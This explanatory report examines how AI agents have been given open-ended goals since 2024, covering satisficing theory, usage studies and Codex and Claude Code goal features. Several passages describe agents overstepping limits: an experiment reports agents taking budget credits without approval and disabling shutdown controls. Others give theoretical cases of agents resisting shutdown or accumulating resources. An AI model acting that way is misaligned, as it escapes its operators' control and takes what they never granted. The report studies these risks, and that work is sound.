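# The trend toward giving AI agents open-ended goals since 2024

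## What makes an agent's goal open-ended, and what is limited ambition?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model reads a situation, calls a tool (such as a web search, a code editor or a payment system), reads the result and picks the next call, repeating this until something stops it. Early agents mostly received a single task with a clear end. Since 2024, some people and firms have given agents much looser goals, such as running a shop, building a company, growing an account or pursuing a line of research. How far practice has shifted is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret without first defining "open-ended", because the term covers several properties that an instruction can have or lack separately.

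The *operator* is the person or firm that deploys an agent and sets its goal. The *brief* is the operator's instruction stating what the agent should achieve. The *harness* is the software around the model, which supplies tools, memory, budgets and repeated prompts. For an agent that manages an office vending machine, the operator is the firm that owns the machine, and the brief may be one sentence long. The harness stores the sales records, passes the model's orders to a wholesaler and prompts the model again every morning.

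An agent may have no end point in practice even if its brief sets a clear one, because the harness may prompt the model again each time it reports that it is done. The harness can also affect how a model behaves, so experimenters try to hold it fixed. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) used one simple harness for all ten models in *Instrumental Choices*, their study of rule-breaking by agents, but still warned that a model and a harness can interact.

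### Three ways for a goal to be open

An operator can leave the *means* open by specifying a result and letting the agent work out how to reach it. How much is left open varies, and briefs are rarely as narrow as they look. For example, an agent told to fix a failing test could make the failure disappear by deleting the test.

A brief can lack an *end point*, a moment or condition at which the work is over. It can also lack a *sufficient level*, an amount of the desired result beyond which the agent need not seek more. People often confuse the two because in many tasks, reaching the sufficient level ends the work. But a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees has a sufficient level and no end point. Its job never finishes, yet 20 degrees is enough, and heating the room to 25 would not do the job better.

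Four briefs, sorted by these properties, look like this:

| Brief | Means | End point | Sufficient level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix this failing test" | Narrow | Yes, when the test passes | Yes, one passing test |
| "Make this program 20% faster and keep all tests passing" | Wide | Yes, when the program meets the target | Yes, 20% |
| "Run this shop at a profit" | Wide | None | Yes, though a low one: income above costs |
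| "Do whatever it takes to maximise your balance" | Wide | None | None |

Each row differs from the row above it in a single column, but the order reflects only the examples chosen, and goals can become open in a different order. For example, the goal "sell as many of these lamps as you can by Friday, at the listed price, to the people on this mailing list" limits the means and ends on a set date, but doesn't specify how many sales would be enough.

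A profit of one dollar would literally satisfy the shop brief. The operator would presumably like more, and an agent might well treat "at a profit" as "as profitably as possible". A sufficient level is part of the brief, but *limited ambition* is a property of the agent. An agent has it if it stops seeking more once it reaches a sufficient level or meets a completion condition, which is a checkable statement of what must be true for the work to count as finished. An agent without limited ambition may keep optimising a program long after reaching the 20% target. If told to maximise a balance, even an agent with limited ambition has no stopping point unless the harness or the agent itself sets a figure.

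The record of any deployment should also state what resources the agent holds and who reviews its actions. Both strongly affect what an open-ended goal can lead to, though neither makes the goal more or less open-ended. The instruction "Maximise your balance" is fairly harmless if the balance is a number in a simulation, but less so if the agent can spend from a company's bank account. A person who approves every payment can decide when the agent has made enough, which the instruction doesn't specify.

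This scheme is a provisional tool, not an established taxonomy. Later sections apply it to each deployment they describe, including the briefs for real shops and for Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business where the agent is prompted to maximise.

### Good enough and best

Theorists of choice studied the idea of "enough" long before AI agents existed. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon could find no evidence that people facing complex choices do the calculations required by standard economic theory, in which a rational person picks the best available option. His example was a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon gave several answers to the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One was that offers often arrive one at a time, so the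 seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

In his Nobel lecture, published as *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described the general procedure, which he had named *satisficing*. The decision maker forms an aspiration as to how good an option to look for, searches, and ends the search on finding one that meets it. *Maximising* means choosing the best option there is. Write E[V | a] for the expected value of an action *a*, meaning the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities, and R for the threshold. In the form that is most useful for comparing agents, the two rules are:

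- Satisficing: accept any action *a* for which E[V | a] ≥ R.
- Maximising: choose the action *a* for which E[V | a] is highest.

Suppose the operator of the office vending machine asks for a profit of $1,000 a month, and the agent has three options (the figures are invented). Leaving the stock alone would earn $800. Restocking the drinks that keep selling out would earn $1,100, give or take $50. Borrowing money for a second machine would give an even chance of a $5,000 profit or a $1,000 loss, for an expected profit of $2,000 (0.5 × 5,000 − 0.5 × 1,000).

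A maximising agent borrows the money. A satisficing agent rejects only the first option, because $800 falls short of the threshold, and may accept either of the others. The satisficing rule does not favour modest plans. The agent chooses restocking or the loan depending on which it examines first. Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict the order in which a person examines alternatives, and there is none for language models either.

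Simon's own 1955 rule was stricter than the expected-value version. It required every possible outcome of an action to be satisfactory, which excludes the loan because one of its outcomes is a loss. But the rule set only a minimum, not a maximum, so a scheme certain to earn $50,000 would pass.

A goal can be limited by adding a ceiling. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose operator specifies a range of acceptable results instead of a quantity to maximise. For example, the operator might ask it to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for no more than one euro each. Buying eleven pieces would be as wrong as buying nine. At every step, the algorithm calculates which results are still achievable and picks actions that keep the expected total within the range. Several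 actions usually meet this condition, and the designers use that freedom to make the agent prefer the more cautious ones. A maximiser has this choice only when options tie for best.

The design has limits that matter for agents in the real world. It guarantees only the expected total, and an even chance of no fruit or twenty pieces also averages ten, so the additional safety criteria are needed. It also requires a complete model of the environment, with the probability of every consequence of every action, and nobody has such a model of a shop.

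A satisficing agent's threshold can be fixed or can move. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives a standard machine-learning version with a fixed threshold, R, in which the agent explores until it finds an action whose value exceeds R, then keeps choosing that action. Simon noted that people's aspirations, by contrast, rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. He thought it possible that, in the long run, these shifts would lead to the same choices as maximising, once the resources used in searching are counted. An operator who raises the vending agent's target every month that it meets the old one is close to asking for as much profit as possible, whatever any single month's brief contains.

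### Why safety researchers have wanted agents that stop

Simon argued for satisficing on the grounds that knowledge and computing power are limited, but the safety case for it would apply even to an agent that could calculate the best option. If more of the result is always better by an agent's goal, then nearly anything that helps produce more is worth having, including money, computing power and the agent's own continued operation. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), argued that advanced systems will show certain tendencies of this kind unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire resources, and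 nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it harms in getting them. The hope is that an agent with limited ambition would at some point stop having such reasons.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its general form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that the argument is supposed to hold even if we know nothing about what the agent ultimately values. When an operator has written a brief, we know more than that, and can ask which kind of openness strengthens which worry. Bostrom's case for self-preservation begins with a goal that extends some way into the future, so it is stronger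 when the goal has no end point. The case for acquiring resources is stronger when no level of achievement counts as enough. A wide choice of means gives the agent room to pursue either aim.

Bostrom also saw that capping the goal is not enough. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected value, and whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, might make them and then count them again in case it had miscounted. It might then check its measuring instruments, and acquire more equipment to check them better. If a second count would raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%, counting again increases the expected value. The agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. A satisficing agent that needed only 95% confidence would have stopped after the first count. The maximiser would also stop eventually if its goal counted extra checks as a loss, but Bostrom's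 example assumes that using more resources has no relevant downside for the agent. A sufficient level stated in the brief therefore limits the agent only if its way of choosing actions respects that level.

Critics of the safety case accept much of its starting point but dispute the later steps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that instrumental convergence supports the claim that shutdown will be catastrophically difficult only with substantial additional assumptions. Agents with many different goals could tend to avoid shutdown in many situations without doing so in the situations where resistance would be catastrophic. An argument about agents with a single goal also does not automatically apply to agents with several, and an agent that has obeying its operator as one of its goals may have a good reason to let the operator switch it off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*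 (2026) examines mathematical work by Turner and colleagues, in which shutdown is a state with no exits and agents avoid it because it closes off their options. The paper finds little argument there that agents that avoid shutdown would also accumulate resources, or that either behavior would lead them to disempower humanity.

These objections seem right about the largest claims, but they don't refute the smaller claim that an agent that always gains from having more has some reason to take more than its operator intended. The operator of a shop or a trading account needs to worry only about this smaller claim.

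Experiments on current models give the smaller claim modest support. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and could take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it had to preserve a training run that was about to be cut off to save money, and could disable the shutdown controls. The agents took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

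Every one of those tasks had an accepted end state, so the experiment shows that such conduct can occur even when a task has a finish, but not whether removing the finish makes it more common. Simon wrote that when no option is good enough, a satisficer can lower its aspiration or consider more options, and that more persistent choosers do more of the latter. If the only options left to add are forbidden, a persistent satisficer that cannot reach its target honestly may be no safer than a maximiser. Limited ambition restrains an agent that has reached its target much more than one that has fallen short.

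The safety case thus depends mainly on the last column of the table, while most talk of agents becoming more autonomous concerns the other two. An operator who moves from "fix this failing test" to "run this shop at a profit" makes a large change by leaving the choice of means to the agent and removing the end point. But the new brief still sets a sufficient level, rather than asking for as much profit as possible. Evidence that briefs have widened since 2024 therefore does not by itself show that sufficient levels are disappearing. That would require evidence that operators who leave more to an agent's judgement have also stopped telling it how much is enough.

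## How much agent use is open-ended, and has the share grown since 2024?

Nobody appears to have counted how many agents are given goals with no end point or no level of success that counts as enough. Researchers have instead measured how long an agent runs, how many steps it takes before a person steps in, who approves its actions and who makes the decisions, which are all easy to get from usage records. By those measures, some users now leave much more to agents than they did in 2025, while typical use has changed far less. These measures mostly concern how freely agents choose their means, which is only one of the three ways a goal can be open.

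### Agents before 2025

Open-ended goals for AI agents predate 2024. AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop in which the model broke a goal into tasks, attempted one, looked at the result and decided what to do next. Its sample settings described an agent that would build and run businesses solely to increase its user's net worth, and one of the suggested goals was to grow a Twitter account. Neither goal has an end point or an amount that counts as enough. The agents seldom got far, and they tended to repeat steps, lose track of what they had done and run up charges for model calls.

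The agents that businesses adopted in 2024 mostly did narrower tasks. A coding agent took a bug report and produced a fix, and a support agent dealt with one customer's request. SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents at the time, also used narrow tasks. The agent received a real problem report from the code-hosting site GitHub, and solved it if its code passed a set of tests.

People wrote open-ended briefs before 2024, but the large usage studies start too late to show directly whether such briefs have become a larger share of agent use since then. While its coding agent, Claude Code, was still new, the AI company Anthropic analysed 500,000 coding-related interactions. It classed 79% of those with Claude Code as "automation", meaning that the AI did the task itself rather than working on it with the user, compared with 49% of those with its ordinary chat service, Claude.ai. People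 were evidently ready to hand whole tasks to an agent as soon as they had one, but those tasks may have been small, with an obvious finish.

### The longest runs have grown, but typical ones have not

The most detailed evidence on running time comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions in Claude Code and on Anthropic's public API. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. On the API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own products, they could examine only single tool calls because they had no reliable way to join them into sessions.

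A Claude Code turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

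A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose users start 10,000 turns in October, of which 9,985 average one minute and 15 last 24 minutes each. If those 15 turns last 46 minutes each in January and nothing else changes, the 99.9th percentile nearly doubles, because it is roughly the length of the tenth-longest turn. The median stays the same, because it depends on the turns in the middle of the list, and total running time rises by about 3%.

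The same count helps explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. If newcomers added 10,000 turns to the January list, all of them short, the 99.9th percentile would become roughly the twentieth-longest turn, which would now be a short one. The figure would fall sharply even if existing users changed nothing. The actual decline was mild because newcomers also start some long turns.

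Anthropic offers two hypotheses for the decline. One is the influx of users, and the other is that people returned from the holidays and moved from hobby projects to "more tightly circumscribed work tasks". If the second is right, part of the earlier rise may reflect spare-time use of agents rather than a lasting change at work. Anthropic also acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect guide to how much users delegate, because a faster model finishes the same job in less time while a more ambitious job takes longer.

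Use of Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, is similarly concentrated. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile ran it for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Outside the company, the median user ran it only intermittently, but daily running time at the 99th percentile grew by about 25% among users on business accounts and about 50% among individuals.

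OpenAI's researchers also used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person working without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% about half a year later. Some of that rise could come from users sending more requests, which gives them more chances to send a large one. If one request in a thousand were that large, a user who sent 20 a month would have a 2% chance of sending at least one, and a user who sent 300 would have a 26% chance. But a fifteenfold rise in requests per user over half a year seems unlikely, so the tasks probably got larger too.

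Larger tasks are not necessarily open-ended, though. Converting a big program from one language to another could take a person weeks, but it has a definite end.

The number of open-ended deployments, which matters more than their share to someone worried about accidents, could have grown a great deal even if the share has not. Weekly active users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. If 1% of them gave it open-ended goals throughout that period, the number doing so also grew more than fivefold. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

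### Who approves, and who decides

By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic infers that people stop checking every action and instead watch the run, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so some of the difference may have existed from the start.

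Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Because these users work for the company that makes Claude, their experience may not apply to other firms.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how independently they let agents work, on a scale from 1 to 5. For testing, 53% answered 4 or 5, but only 34% did for planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%, so an agent's autonomy seems to depend more on who is using it than on the kind of work. Of the respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review,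 and those who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions this way more often. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring who sets the end point. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution.

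The study's planning decisions include "what counts as done", which sets a goal's end point, but the published percentage combines this with the other planning decisions. A user who chose the project and the approach but let Claude judge when the work was complete could score the same 70% as a user who did the reverse.

People also use agents in very different ways, which the averages don't show. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 open-source coding sessions. Agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 41% of them, and humans wrote all of it in 25%.

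The kind of work people give Claude Code has also shifted. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. This is weak evidence of a move toward more open-ended goals. An analysis can nearly always go deeper, while a repair is done once the fault is gone, but many of the tasks that became more common, such as deploying a program, also have a clear end.

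The classifier found no clear goal in 7.7% of sessions, but this figure does not measure the share of open-ended use. A goal can be both clear and open-ended, such as "Maximise your balance", and a session with no clear goal might just be a person looking around.

A vague opening instruction can also be mistaken for an open-ended goal. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions with the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers rarely specified a task at the outset and refined their requests as they went. The first message may lack an end point, but the user gradually supplies one. Codex users seem to work this way too, since the first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work.

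Agents can also work alone on goals that are not open-ended. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, that the Copilot agent produced between August and November 2025. For each one, a developer had assigned Copilot an issue, typically one bug or one new feature. In 58% of cases, nobody gave Copilot any further instruction. This does not always mean that the developer was satisfied, since 38% of these pull requests were closed without being added to the program, compared with 22% of those in which a developer had intervened.

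### Agents that firms have put into production

Programmers dominate all this evidence. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, covering a wider range of fields that included banking, healthcare and corporate services.

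Their best-known result is that 68% of deployed agents execute at most ten steps before a person intervenes. (The limit is given as "fewer than 10" in the paper's results sections.) The researchers kept only the 86 of 306 responses that concerned systems in production or pilot use, and 60 of those answered this question, so 68% is about 41 systems. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random because it came largely from conferences, an online course and professional networks.

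A step limit is also better evidence of oversight than of how open-ended the goal is. An agent told to maximise profit could run for years, stopping every eight steps for a manager's approval. The interviews are more informative about goals. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but none over the objective. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints. That agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do no damage, and its changes had to pass automated checks before reaching the live system.

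A smaller study found equally cautious practice. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and placed each company's most advanced production use on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Level | What AI does in the company | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individuals use tools that the company does not provide | 0 |
| 1 | Assistants help with code, debugging and documentation | 7 |
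| 2 | Agents own specific, bounded tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Agents delegate work to one another under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a high-level statement of intent | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and regenerate software on their own | 0 |

No participant reported Level 5, which describes a goal with no end point because software always needs maintenance. The researchers recruited through professional networks that favoured people already interested in AI, which if anything should have raised the reported levels.

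They attribute this caution to the limits of automated checks. Tests and similar checks catch particular faults but cannot establish that the work does what its requester intended. When nobody can turn that intention into a condition that can be checked, a person has to judge whether the work is done, so the firm cannot remove that person. On this account, firms are most cautious where the goal lacks a clear finish, which is the opposite of what one would expect if open-ended goals were spreading through ordinary business use.

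### Could operators delegate more than they do?

Anthropic concludes from its autonomy study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, operators could give agents much broader tasks without waiting for better models. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that growing trust, more ambitious users and product improvements all played a part. The other is that Anthropic's own staff intervened less often while getting better results.

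Anthropic also compares its figures with those of METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction that March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons beyond 16 hours.

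Anthropic compared an earlier METR estimate for Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code, about 42 minutes. As Anthropic says, the two figures measure different things. METR's five hours are the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes are the time Claude actually ran. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes, which would account for the whole gap. METR's agents also work without interruption, while a long job in Claude Code appears as several short turns if Claude stops to ask questions.

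METR's time horizon is measured at a 50% chance of success, which is far too low for most businesses, so a cautious operator will hand over tasks much shorter than the horizon. METR also has to score each attempt as a success or a failure, so its tasks need a definite finish. A long time horizon therefore doesn't show that a model can run a shop, where the work never finishes and mistakes may take weeks to appear.

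Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's. They tested models as customer-support staff for a simulated online retailer of computer parts, and in December 2025 the best model failed about 40% of 150 tasks. They interpret the ten-step limits in Pan's survey as a sign of real limits in capability. Arithmetic supports the idea that long runs are fragile. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, but fifty steps only about 36% of the time.

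Each conclusion may be right about a different kind of work. A coding agent can run its program, see that it fails and try again, so an early mistake need not ruin later steps. A support agent that misreads a refund request may get no such signal. An overhang therefore seems likely in coding and is much less certain elsewhere, although the models that Ritchie and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest. Even a large overhang would not by itself lead anyone to give agents broader goals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of capability, and the firms in Pan's interviews had clearly made such a decision.

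### What a direct measure would record

An agent's autonomy score is a poor guide to whether its goal is open-ended. Claude rated nearly a million sampled tool calls from Anthropic's public API on how independently the agent was acting, from 1 to 10. Routine health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0, and cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 7.7. The health checks never end, but a healthy system is good enough. The trading may have no end point and no amount of profit that would be enough, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Running times, approval rates and step counts have the same limitation as autonomy scores.

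The existing samples also miss much of the use where open-ended goals are most likely. The study of 400,000 sessions excluded non-interactive use, in which no person is typing and an agent may run on a schedule. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. Its API study dropped any kind of activity with too few customers, so a handful of agents running shops would not appear. None of these studies counts how often people use features that keep an agent on a standing goal, such as Goals in Codex, or services that offer to run a company.

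A goal that doesn't specify how much is enough may do little harm when a person is present, because the person can say when to stop. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they intervened because an agent had changed more than they requested, and 41% often encountered over-engineered solutions. Anthropic found that 7% of interruptions came from users who had received enough help to continue on their own. These people knew what was enough, whether or not they had written it down, but nobody is there to tell an agent that runs overnight.

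A direct measure would start from a random sample of deployments and record, for each one:

- which choices the brief leaves to the agent, and which it rules out
- whether there is an end point, and whether it is a date, a spending limit or a completion condition
- whether the brief states how much is enough, asks for as much as possible or is silent
- whether the harness prompts the model again after it reports that it is done
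- what ended the run, and whether the agent carried on after reaching a sufficient level
- what resources the agent held, and who reviewed its actions

Trained coders, rather than users, should probably do the sorting. Wu and colleagues dropped a five-level scale of autonomy because people in the pilot found the options hard to interpret. Part of the work could be automated. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to score an agent's impact and oversight by inspecting the code that runs it, without running the agent, and a similar inspection could look for the instruction that restarts a model when it stops. A first count for open-source programming would not need a company's cooperation, since the sessions in *SWE-chat* are public and contain more than 229,000 user prompts. To establish a trend since 2024, researchers would have to apply the same categories to records from that year,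 and companies hold most of those records for commercial products.

The results should give open-ended use as a share of both briefs and running time, because the two shares could differ greatly. One agent running for 24 hours takes as much time as 1,920 turns of 45 seconds each.

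## How do agents keep working on one goal for hours or days?

A language model normally finishes its reply and waits for the next message. To keep an agent working overnight, its harness has to restart it each time it stops, and needs a rule for when to leave it stopped. In 2026 the main coding tools made this a standard feature, the *standing goal*, which stays active across many turns or sessions without the user repeating it. The stopping rule matters for limited ambition because it can determine how much work is enough, regardless of when the model would have stopped on its own.

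### From the Ralph loop to Codex Goals

The informal precursor of these features is the Ralph Wiggum technique, which the developer Geoff Huntley published in July 2025. It is one line of shell script that gives a coding agent a file of instructions, waits for it to finish, and repeats this forever. Each pass starts with an empty memory, so the agent learns what earlier passes did by reading the files they left behind. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, a first-hand account, Dex (2026), a maker of coding tools, says the main point of the technique is to divide a large job into small pieces and start each one fresh, and that running forever is incidental.

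Huntley used the loop to build an entire programming language, Cursed, first in C, then in Rust and finally in Zig. He also noticed that if the loop runs too long, the agent starts adding strange features, such as support for post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers). He called this "overbaking". The script has no exit, so it restarts the agent even when nothing useful remains to be done.

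Dex tried the loop on a messy codebase. He and a colleague spent about an hour writing coding standards, and he then told the agent to make the code match them. After six hours the agent claimed to have finished, but the loop had no end point of its own, so Dex stopped it and sent the result for review. His colleagues mostly liked it, but it soon conflicted with other changes to the code and nobody merged it. Dex now runs such loops once a night and merges the small changes as they come.

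Anthropic released an official Ralph plugin for Claude Code in December 2025. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI added an experimental `/goal` command to the command-line version of Codex. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, by the software developer Willison (2026), describes the command as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. Unlike the original, it ends when Codex judges the goal complete or uses up its budget. OpenAI made the command generally available on 21 May. In its announcement, reproduced by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp, the company promised that Codex would keep working towards a milestone "even across hours or days". Claude Code gained a command with the same name that month, according to claude-core's *The /goal Command*.

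### One goal from brief to stop

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists six things that a strong Goal usually defines. Its main example is an online shop with a slow checkout. The measure is p95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish.

| Element | What it settles | In the checkout example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What must be true at the end | p95 latency is below 120 milliseconds |
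| Verification surface | What evidence proves it | The checkout benchmark |
| Constraints | What must not get worse | The correctness tests still pass |
| Boundaries | What the agent may use | The checkout service, the benchmark's test data and related tests |
| Iteration policy | How to choose the next attempt | Record the change, the result and the best next experiment |
| Blocked stop condition | When to give up and report | The benchmark cannot run, or no valid path remains |

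When the user enters this brief, Codex stores it with the thread, which is the record of one session's prompts, outputs and tool calls. It also stores the goal's status, budget and progress. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the brief is both the agent's first instruction and the test of whether the work is complete.

The agent then begins a turn. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes the usual cycle of planning, editing code, running tests, reading the results, repairing failures and updating notes. Codex normally reports back and waits when a turn ends. If a goal is active, it checks that the thread is idle, that the user has not sent a new message and that some budget remains. If all three are true, it adds a continuation prompt and the agent starts another turn.

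*Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the continuation prompt also instructs the model to audit its work by breaking the objective into testable parts and checking each against concrete evidence, such as test output. The prompt instructs the model not to accept indirect signs of success as proof.

Suppose checkout latency starts at 180 milliseconds and the agent's first change brings it down to 135. (These two figures are OpenAI's, and the rest of the run is invented.) That still misses the target, so the agent continues. Its second change keeps copies of frequently used data and brings latency down to 112, but two correctness tests now fail because some customers see old prices, so the goal is still not met. A third change refreshes the copies more often. Latency rises to 117, but every test passes, and the model calls a tool that marks the goal complete.

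The agent might have reached 90 milliseconds with more work, but the brief did not require that, so Codex does not start another turn. The completion condition acts like the threshold in Simon's rule, so the system as a whole stops once the result meets the target, even if the model alone would have kept optimising.

The run could also have ended without success. If the agent reaches its budget of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies meter use, Codex gives it a different prompt with instructions to stop substantive work and summarise progress and obstacles. Codex records this as hitting a limit, not as completing the goal. If the benchmark will not run, the agent should stop and report what it needs. The user can also pause or clear the goal at any time. If the agent uses no tools during a continuation turn, Codex skips the next automatic restart, which keeps an idle loop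 from wasting money.

OpenAI lets the model start a goal and declare it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it.

### A separate judge in Claude Code

After each turn in Claude Code, a smaller and faster model reads the completion condition and the conversation so far, then returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude receives the smaller model's reason as guidance for its next turn. A verdict of "met" or "impossible" clears the goal.

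Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) explains why a user might state a criterion for when the work is done. Without one, Claude has to decide for itself what is "good enough" and may stop early. In the example given, a user asks Claude to raise a homepage's score on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages out of 100, to at least 90, and to stop after five attempts. Each time Claude tries to stop, a judge sends it back to work unless the page has reached 90 or Claude has used all five attempts.

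OpenAI, too, recommends Goals to people who keep having to type "Keep going", so both commands are meant for people who find that agents stop too soon. This creates some pressure against agents that stop at "enough", but the pressure is mild because the user decides what is enough instead of the model, and Claude isn't asked to go beyond the user's target.

The limits on how long an agent runs are not strict. In Claude Code, the user writes a limit such as "stop after 20 turns" into the condition. Claude reports its progress against the limit and the judge reads that report, so enforcement depends on a model's judgement rather than a counter in the software. Codex has token budgets, but Vaughan's *Goal Mode* (2026) calls them advisory because a fast model can exceed them before the wrap-up prompt arrives. He suggests 100,000 to 500,000 tokens for a small repair and two to ten million for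 a large migration, with a spending limit on the user's account as a backstop.

Claude Code also has some mechanical stops. According to Anthropic's documentation, the loop ends after several turns in a row without tool use, and the goal pauses after three automatic retries of a failed connection. When a goal is waiting on a background job, Claude Code can wake an idle session up to three times between the user's messages to check on it. Earlier versions had no limit.

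### How firmly do these tools require an end point?

A standing goal leaves more of the means to the agent than an ordinary prompt does and lets it work much longer. But the guides recommend defining the finish more explicitly than most people do in conversation. OpenAI advises against using a Goal when the finish line is vague, such as "Make this better", and its *Follow a goal* recommends the command for work with "a verifiable stopping condition". In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) puts goal-driven work at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 and considers it useful only if software can measure the stopping condition.

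Users can ignore this guidance. Vaughan warns that a brief such as "Make this codebase better" will send Codex drifting confidently through unrelated files for hours, so Codex evidently accepts vague goals. OpenAI's own guide is also less strict outside performance work. In its example brief for reproducing a finance paper, the goal is the "strongest evidence-backed reproduction", with no definition of how strong is enough. However, the agent must finish with a report that separates what it confirmed from what it only approximated.

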